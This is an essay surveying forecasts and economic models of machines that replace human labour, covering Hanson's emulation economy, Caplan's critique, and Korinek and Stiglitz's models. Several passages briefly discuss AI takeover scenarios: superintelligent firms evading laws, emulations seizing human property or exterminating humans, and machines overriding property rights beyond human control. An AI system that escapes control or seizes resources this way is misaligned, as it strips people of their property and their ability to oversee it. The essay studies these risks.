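Alexander's last exception is harder to dismiss. A philanthropist might set up an automated foundation that supports mathematics and has no human owner. Alexander thought this would matter little if the foundation held only 0.1 per cent of the money. But its share could grow, like that of Bostrom's growth-maximisers, if it reinvested more of its returns than people did. It would have no shareholders to demand a dividend, but a government could require it to pay out money. American law already requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year.

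He doubted that governments could control such organisations if they existed only as software spread across many countries. His examples included the DAO, a leaderless investment fund that ran on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Within weeks of his essay, somebody used a flaw in the fund's code to take about a third of the money. Most Ethereum users then agreed to change the network's shared record so investors could get their money back. People could still overrule software that was supposed to run without them, although this took many of them acting together.

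A reader of the essay objected that nobody could easily replace billions of consumers, and that even if most people lost their jobs, a few million exceptionally rich owners would keep buying things. This is a good reply to the idea of an economy with no human customers, but it gives little reason to think that people other than the owners would do well. Alexander hoped that governments or charities would give each citizen some shares, and thought the result would be really good for a time.

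Only the first half of the essay fits a world of obedient machines. In the second half, Alexander supposed that companies run by superintelligent programs would find ways round any law in order to raise their share price, which is a failure of control. He did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

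### States that cannot opt out

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, gave a more general account of how competition limits what societies can choose, covering technology of every kind. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a critical term for the naive belief that inventions shape society whatever people do. Historians who study one invention closely tend to find that people argued over its design and chose among alternatives.

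Dafoe argued that both views can be right at different scales. A government or a firm may have real choices over a few years, but over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition removes the choices that leave a society weak, because weak societies lose wars, fall into poverty or copy their rivals. He called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Moravec had made a similar argument about automation in 1988, and Dafoe later brought the idea into his research agenda on governing AI.

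Japan illustrates the mechanism. Its rulers severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that it open its ports. After 1868 a new government built railways and factories, conscripted an army and ended the privileges of the samurai. Its leaders chose these reforms, but they had seen what foreign powers were doing to China and knew what might happen to Japan without them. China faced a similar threat but made fundamental economic changes about three decades later, after losing a war to Japan. Competition therefore left China's rulers a good deal of freedom for a generation, though the country suffered badly for the delay. Governments might have much less time if machines made growth and war faster.

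Competition between states can also override the owners who would otherwise stop Alexander's loop. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and would be crushed unless it caught up in ten. The state put an enormous share of output into steel, machinery and more factories, and kept exporting grain to pay for foreign equipment while millions of people starved. There were no private shareholders to demand dividends, and citizens could not vote for more bread. Fear of foreign rivals was only one cause, since Stalin's policies made the famine far worse than competition required. Still, an economy can expand heavy industry while doing terrible harm to its people, even when it depends on their work.

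### Whether rights depend on being useful

Competition between states has also given governments reasons to treat people better. Japan made primary schooling compulsory in 1872, a year before it introduced conscription, and modern armies and factories work better with people who can read. In *Homo Deus* (2016), Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that modern states came to value every individual partly because they needed millions of soldiers and workers. He warned that if machines take over both jobs, governments and elites may no longer place much value on most people. He called people left without an economic role the "useless class".

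He pointed to revolutionary France, which ordered mass conscription in 1793, and asked whether it was a coincidence that the French had proclaimed universal rights in the same period. He also cited President Woodrow Wilson, who urged the Senate in 1918 to give women the vote and said that America could not have fought the war without them. In another example, the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

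The military half of the argument is older. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) of *The Pursuit of Power*, by the historian William McNeill, summarises his view that the cost and scarcity of weapons affect how concentrated power is. A ruler with a fleet of armed drones needs money and a few technicians, rather than the many people it takes to carry cheap muskets.

The French example is weaker than it looks, because the Declaration of the Rights of Man came in 1789, four years before mass conscription. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war. People have also often been useful without gaining any rights. Russia's nobles lived on the work of serfs, who also filled the army, yet serfdom lasted until 1861. American slaves were so valuable to their owners that the owners went to war to keep them.

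These cases suggest that being useful helps people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate. A factory worker can strike or take another job, and a conscript who hates his government may desert. Serfs and slaves had far fewer ways to refuse, and their masters could use force against those who tried. This version of Harari's claim fits the history better, but it is no more reassuring about the future, because refusing to work has no effect on an employer who does not need workers.

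Rich countries do protect many people who are not economically useful. Britain began paying state pensions in 1909 to poor people over 70, who were too old to be soldiers and had mostly stopped working. Laws now also protect severely disabled people who will never have a job. Harari could answer that useful people voted for these laws, partly to protect their families and themselves in old age. The laws are good evidence that voters care about more than usefulness, but weaker evidence of how a country would treat its people if none of its voters were useful.

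Rights can also outlast the reason for granting them. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, but 18-year-olds can still vote. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and its welfare state kept growing. But both governments still needed most of their citizens to work and pay taxes.

States that depend on oil and gas are a closer test. Qatar's government gets most of its revenue from them, and foreigners do most of the country's work. Its citizens receive free health care and well-paid public jobs but have very little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Neither country is a perfect comparison, since most Norwegians still work and Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens to support. But they suggest that a government may keep people comfortable without needing their labour, and that people are more likely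 to keep political power if they secure it before the money arrives.

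## The Age of Em: a forecast of an economy of emulations, 2016

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society in which a much larger population of emulations does most of the work while biological humans live comfortably, a little like Qatar's citizens among foreign workers. Hanson had argued since 1994 that free copying would drive emulations' wages down to subsistence. The book describes the rest of the society that might follow, with details such as its cooling pipes and swear words.

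### One new technology and standard theory

Hanson added one new technology to today's world and tried to change as little else as possible. He assumed that engineers could cheaply emulate particular human brains, copy the emulations and run them at different speeds. He also assumed that nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them, beyond small "tweaks", and that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. He then worked through the consequences one subject at a time, using results that most specialists accept.

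Hanson's treatment of working hours, which Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2016) on the blog Slate Star Codex, is typical. According to research that Hanson cited, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, and rest restores it about ten times as fast. People therefore need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, with breaks no more than an hour or two apart. Emulations tire in the same way, so Hanson expected employers to design many tasks to last about an hour.

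Hanson tried to predict what would happen, whether or not anyone would want it. When he had to choose between possibilities, he chose the most likely or the simplest, and he usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation. That assumption affects almost everything in the book. He accepted that strong global regulation of copying could prevent the outcome he described, but thought it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

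Several reviewers doubted that anyone could forecast in such detail. Clegg (2016), a science writer, remarked that some guesses about the future are bound to be correct, which is luck rather than accuracy. Alexander looked up Hanson's most ambitious example of successful forecasting, an article from 1900 about life a century later, and judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Its author expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander thought Hanson made the same kind of mistake in assuming that competition would lead emulations to adopt the best institutions.

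Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10 per cent allowing for the chance that they would not. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the interviewer Fitch gives Hanson's odds of a completely accurate forecast as less than one in a thousand. Ten independent guesses, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, would all be right about that often. One wrong guess usually does little harm to the others, because few of the book's sections depend on earlier ones, but a mistake about which people would be copied would affect nearly every section.

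### The baseline in numbers

Hanson's baseline economy doubles about once a month, whereas today's takes about 15 years. He reached this figure in two ways. First, factories already take only one to three months to produce machines equivalent to those they contain, and in an economy of emulations they could produce the workers too. Second, he extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth. In the book's *Introduction* he estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up by a factor of about 250 and then by about 67. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

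In a harsh review on Econlib (2016), Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning laws, shortages of natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow construction, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Two earlier jumps in growth are very little evidence for the size of a third, as Hanson admitted, but they count against Caplan's near-certainty that another is impossible.

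The era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaced it. Monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times as large after one year and nearly 17 million times as large after two. The typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience growth of about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, which is slower than most rich countries grow now.

Billions or perhaps trillions of emulations would live in a few hot, crowded cities, where computer hardware and cooling pipes each filled about half the space. Most would be copies of the thousand humans best suited to the work, though in an interview Hanson said "the best few hundred" (Klein, 2016, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*). Because an employer could fill every vacancy with copies of the best candidate, the second-best might get no work. Hanson called all the copies of one person a clan.

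Hanson expected wages to fall close to subsistence surprisingly early. Once 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks existed, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of an emulation's hardware, power and cooling. Emulations might work 12 hours of each day they experienced.

Hanson expected most emulations at any moment to be "spurs". Like the short-lived copies Shulman had described, spurs would do one task, lasting perhaps an hour, and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thought they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, which is plausible because an ordinary emulation that works 8 to 12 hours a day needs hardware for all 24.

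### Rich, distant and mostly ignored

Biological humans would live far from these cities, in a world that changed little during the era. They could not earn wages, but they would start out owning almost everything the new economy grew from. Hanson expected their share of the world's wealth to fall while their total wealth rose fast. If the economy grew 4,000-fold in a year and the human share fell from nearly everything to a tenth, humans would still be about 400 times richer.

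As in 1994, this would help only people who owned something. Hanson told Klein that everyone should have assets or insurance to cover their needs in such a future, and that people should prepare now, because the change might take as little as five years once it began. If Caplan's doubts about growth were right and bottlenecks held it to a few per cent a year, people who lost their jobs would wait decades for their investments to make up the loss. But the same bottlenecks might also slow the production of emulations and so protect wages for longer.

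Hanson expected most humans to have a far smaller share of influence over the world than before. He thought emulations would feel gratitude towards humans, but not respect. The difference in speed alone would make it hard for humans to take part in government, since a six-week election campaign would last more than a century for a typical emulation. Hanson thought that giving each emulation one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed might work better. If the same rule applied to humans, each would have a thousandth of a typical emulation's vote.

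Caplan objected to calling such people "marginalized". If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would call them that, because they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. Hanson agreed that humans could own most of the new economy for a while and decide how to spend its surplus. But in a comment under Caplan's review, he asked how much control stockholders have over public companies today. Shareholders who read quarterly accounts would have even less control over managers who had worked 250 years of their own time since the last report.

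Humans would also depend on emulations respecting their property. Hanson repeated his argument that pensioners are safe because robbing them would threaten institutions that everyone relies on, and added that retired emulations would be vulnerable too. Caplan answered with a calculation much like Shulman's about wars. If each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he wrote, the chance in one human year would be about 40 per cent. That result requires about a hundred generations. At Hanson's typical speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty, and the chance would be about 18 per cent, which is still far higher than the risk any pensioner faces now.

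Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the first year or two. Caplan reported that in their public debate in October 2016, Hanson gave a 30 per cent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the report, on Econlib (2016), that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent. He therefore did not rule out a substantial chance that the comfortable retirement might soon end in extinction.

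### Whether it is good to be an emulation

Hanson thought this future was tolerable partly because humans would get rich, but mainly because he believed the emulations' lives would be worth living. Most would be poor, but as he had told Grace's readers, their poverty need not involve hunger or sickness. Many would also remember long careers and much recent leisure. Most would be capable, hard-working people who loved their jobs, and Hanson thought productive people tend to be happier. A world with so many of them would do well if judged by how many beings find life worthwhile.

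Hanson expected many readers to dislike the em world anyway. He argued that foragers would have disliked farming and farmers would dislike much of modern life, so he asked readers to consider the new world from its residents' point of view before disowning them as descendants. He added that almost all humans before the last few centuries had lived near subsistence. Caplan replied that middle-class parents would not feel better about a child's poverty if they learned that nearly every animal in history had shared it.

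Alexander thought it was reasonable to defend one's own values even if they were provincial and arbitrary. The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He conceded that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working 18 hours a day because employers selected them for it. Selection does not make such happiness false, but emulations who never wanted friendship or idleness could not say whether a life with more of either would be better.

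### Why competition would leave minds human

Hanson's favourable judgement depends on emulations staying recognisably human, and Alexander doubted that they would. Hanson expected emulations to suppress their sexual desires if this did not make them less productive. Alexander thought employers would go much further. Stimulant drugs already help people concentrate, and most of their drawbacks would disappear for a mind that had no body and could restart from a saved copy. Employers might also learn to control the parts of an emulation's brain that produce pleasure, and so make it want nothing except its task.

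Alexander thought that if such changes were fully used, there would be almost no interesting difference between an economy of emulations and the one in his essay of the same year, an automated economy that served nobody. He suspected that Hanson had kept emulations human for the same reason *Star Wars* kept human pilots in its starfighters, which is that people enjoy stories about characters like themselves. He agreed, though, that ordinary humans could probably live on their investments alongside such an economy, at least for a while.

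In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that apparently wasteful habits are often useful. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive. A wandering mind may notice a problem or an opportunity that a focused one misses, and workers who build good relationships often do better than those who focus only on their tasks. These abilities evolved because they helped people compete, so he expected employers to adapt them instead of removing them. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist, was the kind of person employers in an economy of emulations would want to copy unchanged.

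This is a good reason to expect managers, inventors and psychiatrists to keep most of their human abilities. It applies less well to spurs, who Hanson thought would do most of the work. A copy that exists for an hour does not need to make friends in the office, and an employer could suppress curiosity in the copy while preserving it in the original. A reader of Hanson's reply also pointed out that small improvements could be very profitable. A company selling a version of a worker that needed 10 per cent less computing power could collect fees from a whole industry until someone produced a better one.

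Hanson assumed that brains would be too complex to alter much at first, and he expected the features that support social life to last longest. He said he was not offering long-term assurances. Since the book covers only a year or two, he and Alexander could both be right if emulations start out human and become less so.

### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan thought that emulations would be docile from the beginning, because employers would choose whom to copy. If only a thousand people supplied most of the workforce, he argued, employers could pick humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also expected that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard emulations as human, so their creators could treat them as slaves. In a later Econlib post (2016), he described how an employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel,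 and use their results to set the standard for every other copy.

Hanson agreed that slavery was possible but did not expect it to be common. When wages barely cover the cost of existing, an owner gains little by not paying them. He thought threats of pain worked only for routine physical labour, and that the best guide to emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody tortures. Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb. He also argued that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them. Hanson's studies of motivation mostly concern people who can leave, so they are weak evidence of what threats could get out of people who cannot.

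Hanson had a better reply, about how the first emulations would be made. He wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people copied would either expect good treatment or be killed against their will. Someone who thought, like Caplan, that an emulation was an unfeeling machine would be unlikely to volunteer to die to create one. But volunteers would also need someone to keep the promises made to them, through thousands of generations of copies.

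Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63 per cent, and traced half of the 12 to Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. Without that belief, he wrote, Caplan would have found only 31 per cent wrong. The exercise measured agreement between two economists rather than the accuracy of the forecasts, but it shows how much of the book's detail depends on the personalities of a few people.

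The dispute also affects what happens to humans. Hanson's emulations earn and save for themselves, so the human share of wealth slowly falls, while Caplan's emulations own nothing, so humans keep all the wealth and have no revolt to fear. Caplan's emulations are controllable machines in the sense used here, although their makers get obedience by choosing the right people to copy. A reader of Caplan's review suggested that a small group of humans would control the emulations from the start and collect the rewards, and nothing in Caplan's argument implies that other humans would receive anything.

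### Designed AI came first

Hanson expected emulations to arrive within about a century and other human-level AI to take longer. He had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching it would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that formal surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of less than fifty years, and that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists for a similar estimate about emulation. He also noted that engineers usually succeed without copying biology; the Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, did not flap its wings. Bayesian Investor, in a review titled *The Age of Em* (2016), considered the assumption that intelligence is hard to understand among the book's most uncertain.

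Alexander was right that designed AI would come before emulations. Designed AI systems now write software and do other skilled work, while nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. Hanson may still have been right that intelligence is hard to understand, but developers did not need the understanding he thought was missing. They train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data and often cannot explain how the results work.

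Hanson wrote that emulation requires fast enough computers, detailed enough scans and good enough models of brain cells. Scanning has advanced a good deal since 2016. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, along with recordings of activity from about 75,000 of its neurons. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that mouse sample.

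Models of cells are further behind. Scientists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. A computer model based on the fly's wiring has correctly predicted which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed, but it treats neurons as simple, nearly identical units and does not learn. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but gives much less information about how strongly they affect one another or how experience changes them. An emulated lawyer would need all of this to retain their legal knowledge. For this reason, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, treats recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a working model as separate problems.

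### What applies to AI that can be copied

Several of Hanson's conclusions, including his copying rule, depend only on workers being software. Companies already use something close to spurs when they routinely start a copy of an AI system for one task and end it when the task is done. Growth could also speed up for the same reason as in his baseline, and people who live on wages might again need another income.

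Human wages might fall less evenly with designed AI than with emulations. Hanson told Klein that when machines are very different from people, it is more plausible that people and machines will each keep the many jobs they do better. Emulations are such close substitutes for people that if they were much better at any job, they would probably be better at almost all of them. Designed AI can be excellent at mathematics but poor at some tasks that a child finds easy, which gives people more time to move into other work, though that work may not last.

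The income would also go to different owners. Hanson expected wages to take a larger share of the world's income than they do now, because emulations would earn wages and spend most of them on staying alive. A company that owns an AI system pays the running costs itself and keeps the rest of the income. As in Caplan's version, humans as a group would then have no reason to lose wealth to the machines, but the gains might go to very few people.

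Hanson's reassurances carry over least well to AI systems. He could argue that emulations would enjoy their work, value friendship and feel grateful to humans because they would begin as copies of people who did. AI systems learn from human writing and can imitate these attitudes, but learning and imitation are much weaker evidence that they have them. Bostrom and Shulman likewise warned in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that human norms may not suit minds that differ from ours in important ways.

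The argument about retirement is also weaker for AI systems. Hanson thought that emulated brains would become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, so every working emulation could expect to become slow and dependent on its savings, much like a human. AI systems have no such retirement to save for. When a company replaces one with a newer model, there is no retired system that wants the courts to protect old property, so humans would lose the allies whose interests were most like their own.

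## Economists on machines that replace labour, 2012 to 2018

Hanson described emulations that earn and save, while other economists of the time modelled machines as ordinary capital, whose earnings go to its owner. When people are harmed in these models, it is usually because those who lose their wages do not own the machines.

### How better machines can impoverish the young

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) showed in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* that better machines can shift income from the young to the old and leave every later generation worse off. Income shifts this way because young workers have little to sell except unskilled labour, while older people have skills and savings.

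In their model, people live for two periods. A young person does unskilled work, spends half the wage and saves the rest. The savings pay for machines and training, which provide all of the person's income in old age. Output in their example is

Q = 10 × N^0.6 × S^0.4, with N = L + u × M

where L is unskilled labour, fixed at 1, S is skill, M is the number of machines, and u is how many unskilled workers each machine can replace. (The paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results fit 0.6 and 0.4.)

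At first u is 1. Then better software unexpectedly raises it to 10. The table shows the results. The figures for saving and for the income of the old follow from the other two rows.

| | Before | When machines improve | One period later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Saving by the young | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
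| Income of the old | 13.0 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 20.6 |

Output nearly triples at once, and the old, who own the machines and the skills, receive almost all of it. The young earn and save half as much as before, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and less training, and most of the gain in output disappears.

In this example, the wage falls from 2.53 to 2.03 because savers move their money out of training and into machines. Sachs and Kotlikoff wrote that the loss of capital pushes wages down further, but when people in the model expect the improvement, the wage drops straight to 2.03, before anyone has saved less. Lower saving does reduce total output.

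Whether the outcome counts as "misery" also depends on how one weighs consumption at different ages. People born after the change consume 60 per cent less when young than their grandparents did, and nearly 60 per cent more when old. Sachs and Kotlikoff gave equal weight to proportional changes at each age, and on that measure lifetime welfare falls from 5.76 to 4.58. Someone who cared mostly about consumption in old age might prefer the new arrangement.

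Better machines do not always lower wages. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is 2, then when machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 2 per cent more machines per worker. In the general version of the model, better machines lower the unskilled wage only if

ε(machines, unskilled) > ε(skilled, the rest) / θ

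where θ is the share of income that goes to skilled labour. If θ is 0.4 and the elasticity on the right is 1, the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers has to exceed 2.5. The example assumes that it is infinite, so that a machine can do everything an unskilled worker does.

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's remedy, the government takes about a fifth of the old generation's machines when the machines improve. It keeps these machines, replaces them as they wear out, and pays the rest of their earnings to each new generation of young workers. The old are still almost twice as well off as the generation before them. Later generations reach a welfare of about 16, nearly three times the original level. The levy works so well partly because it is a surprise, since people who had seen one levy might expect another and save less.

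### Code that outlasts its authors

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models how past work competes with present work. In 2013, for example, the world computer chess champion, a program called Junior, could beat any human, so nobody needed to hire programmers to write another program that could.

Suppose firms need 100 units of code in each generation. If all of it becomes useless within a generation, programmers have to write 100 new units each time. If an invention lets 70 per cent of it survive, they have to write only 30. At first the invention raises programmers' pay, because code that lasts longer is worth more, so they save more and the economy booms. Then the stock of old code builds up, demand for programmers falls, and so do saving and investment. In some versions of the model, the economy ends up producing less than before the invention.

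This model and Sachs and Kotlikoff's both assume that parents leave their children nothing. If people cared about their descendants as much as themselves, a shortage of capital would raise interest rates and families would immediately save more. Benzell and colleagues cited strong evidence that most families do not behave this way. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found in *Robots* that better robots are more likely to harm later generations when people save little and when buyers readily switch from handmade goods to automated ones. In some cases a small improvement did lasting harm even though a large one would have done lasting good.

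In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015), the labour economist Richard Freeman argued that workers could gain from the machines that replace them if they owned part of that capital, for example through shares in the firms that employ them. His remedy is fairly hopeful, since it needs no annual vote on taxes, although Berg, Buffie and Zanna placed him with Sachs and Kotlikoff among the pessimists in *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2016). Its weakness is that a worker whose savings are all in her employer's shares can lose her job and her savings at the same time.

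### When an innovation can benefit everyone

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, criticized economists for saying that technology *can* make everybody better off without saying how to make this happen.

They began by imagining that people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would become lorry drivers or inventors of driverless lorries. Those who became rich inventors would pay those who lost their jobs, so everyone would welcome the invention. No insurer sells such a policy because it would have to exist before anyone had thought of the invention. Once people can describe the danger, the premium is already high. The inventors, who would have to pay, also know more than the drivers about what is coming.

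Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that taxing the winners to compensate the losers does not interfere with an ideal market, because the same payments would have been made in an ideal market. This is a good answer to people who oppose redistribution as inefficient, but it will not persuade those who think inventors are entitled to what they earn.

Whether workers can be compensated for an invention depends on how much it costs to transfer money to them. Suppose an invention gives inventors $100 and takes $30 from workers. If the government can transfer money at no cost, moving $40 to the workers leaves the inventors $60 ahead and the workers $10 ahead. But if each dollar that reaches a worker costs the inventors $4, because of lost effort and tax avoidance, replacing the workers' $30 would cost the inventors $120, more than they gained. Workers would then have good reason to resist the invention,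 which is why Korinek and Stiglitz called the machine-breaking Luddites rational.

An invention can even leave everyone worse off if markets work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is American farming before the Great Depression. Better methods lowered crop prices and farm incomes. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to a city and learn a new trade, and they bought fewer factory goods, so city workers suffered too. Most economists give bank failures and monetary policy a larger part in the Depression than this account does. But the danger it describes is real, because workers may need savings to leave a declining trade just when the decline has wiped them out.

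Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that a government unable to make direct transfers could shorten patents, which would lower prices sooner and weaken the incentive to invent machines that replace workers. Benzell and colleagues warned that making all technology open source, a cruder version of this idea, could make matters worse. Korinek and Stiglitz also considered subsidising jobs instead of giving people cash, in case people need work for its meaning as well as its pay, though they noted that most people find meaning in retirement.

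### A valley that machines can outbid people for

Korinek and Stiglitz's main model, like Hanson's, treats total labour as the sum of human and machine labour. In the short run, an extra machine lowers the wage, and every dollar that existing workers lose goes to the owners of capital.

In the long run, the effect on wages depends on whether anything needed for production stays scarce. If firms can build factories and tools as easily as machine workers, they will build more of both, and the wage can return to its old level even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, its owners receive the gains and real wages fall.

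People can end up worse off even if their wages don't fall, because they also need land. Suppose a valley has 1,000 acres and 100 tenants, who each spend $10,000 a year on rent. An acre rents for $1,000, so each tenant has ten acres, and each needs two to live on. Firms then start spending $9 million a year to rent land for solar panels and data centres. Total spending on land rises to $10 million, so an acre costs $10,000 and a tenant can rent only one. Her wage hasn't changed, and machines may have made her clothes and phone almost free, but she can no longer live in the valley.

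A tax on rent could solve the problem. If the tenants are to have two acres each, the firms get the other 800. The firms spend $9 million on that land, so rent is $11,250 an acre. Two acres then cost $22,500, and each tenant needs an extra $12,500. For all 100 tenants that comes to $1.25 million, about 11 per cent of all the rent in the valley. If the firms spend ten times as much, the necessary tax rises to about 19 per cent. However much they spend, it stays below 20 per cent, the share of the land the tenants use.

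The landlords could easily afford the 11 per cent tax, since they would still receive $10 million a year, ten times what they received before the firms came. Taxing land also does not reduce the amount of land, so the government can collect the tax without shrinking output. Korinek and Stiglitz relied on this when they argued that machines could leave everyone better off even if they fully replaced workers.

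They said the politics of redistribution was beyond the scope of their paper, but they mentioned two reasons to doubt that redistribution would happen. Rich innovators might use their influence to resist taxes. They might also stop supporting public education, which had been in their interest only while they needed skilled workers.

### Machines that live for themselves

At the end of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz stopped assuming that humans own the machines. They considered a case in which people cannot or do not claim ownership of superintelligent systems, and described a Malthusian race between the human and machine populations.

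People use food and housing to raise the next generation in much the same way as they always have. Machines are made from energy, silicon and aluminium with the help of other machines, and computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years. In Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario, people would benefit at first, because machines would be very productive trading partners and would mostly need materials that people hardly use. Later, demand from the growing number of machines would raise the price of land and energy until people could not afford them, as Moravec had feared. Korinek and Stiglitz thought the human population could shrink without starvation, if more and more couples decided that they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

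Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1 per cent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun; other estimates are nearer 0.01 per cent. Energy use would equal all of that solar energy after ten to fourteen doublings. If it doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's model, that would take about 15 to 20 years. Korinek and Stiglitz allowed that machines might escape such limits, for instance by collecting energy beyond the Earth.

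As a remedy, Korinek and Stiglitz proposed a kind of human "reservation". People own land and other scarce resources now, and if the law stopped them from selling, rising prices could not drive them out. In the valley, each tenant would have two acres that she could never give up. Korinek and Stiglitz thought a ban on sales was necessary because machines might be more patient than people and could earn more from the land, so the machines would keep making tempting offers. For energy, which people use up, they suggested a permanent right to a yearly amount, or an income that rises with the price of energy.

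American history partly supports the ban. In 1887 Congress began dividing tribal reservations into individual plots, which owners could eventually sell. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres, partly through sales and partly because the government declared much of the land surplus. Rules against selling might have prevented the sales, but Congress could still have changed those rules.

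Korinek and Stiglitz had the same worry. Their plan assumed that the machines would not use their powers to cancel human property rights. They thought people might keep control of machines only somewhat cleverer than themselves, perhaps by threatening to switch off the computers, but that if the gap grew too large, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. Courts do protect a two-year-old's inheritance, but they are run by other adults, who care about children.

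The people at risk therefore differ between the two halves of the paper. People without land or capital are in danger if humans own the machines, while other humans collect the rent. If the machines own themselves, even landowners are safe only as long as the machines respect their titles to the land.

### Whether machines remain complements

Tyler Cowen discussed Korinek and Stiglitz's paper at a conference in September 2017 and wrote a chapter for the conference volume. *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowen 2019) pointed out that a person who loses wages to a machine also gains as a consumer, because copies of software cost almost nothing. This gain does not extend to things that remain scarce, and Cowen too expected energy and possibly land to limit production. He suggested giving everyone some land, a grant at birth or shares in a public investment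 fund. He thought a little wealth might replace a wage if prices were low enough.

By July 2026 Cowen accepted that AI would be very powerful, but he still did not expect mass unemployment. In a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), he cited comparative advantage and said many jobs still require humans. He expected large numbers of people to gather data that AI systems lack, take part in experiments, and help other countries adapt AI to their own wishes. He also expected change to be slow, since the United States took about 40 years to distribute electricity well.

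As the comparison with horses showed, comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Cowen's examples are more useful. Human test subjects are hard to replace, because regulators want to know what a drug does to a human body, even if they trust a simulation. Work gathering data is less secure. Cowen thought people would play the major role in it even after good humanoid robots arrived, but he gave little reason why robots could not eventually do most of it. But he was discussing mainly the lifetimes of people already working, while Korinek and Stiglitz were discussing machines that can replace people completely, so both views could be right.

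In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested data for signs that computing was about to cause an explosion in growth. He thought such an explosion depended mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. In the main example that Hanson quotes in *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25.

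A standard formula shows why the exact elasticity is so important. If effective capital per worker grows by a factor x, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is multiplied by

x^(1 − 1/σ)

where σ is the elasticity. Suppose capital starts with 30 per cent of income. At an elasticity of 1.25, a thousandfold increase in effective capital per worker raises its share to 63 per cent, and a millionfold increase to 87 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.8, the thousandfold increase instead cuts capital's share to about 7 per cent, because workers become the bottleneck and collect most of the gains. Even at 1.25, wages keep rising in this kind of model, since each worker has more and better equipment. Workers lose their share of income without becoming poorer.

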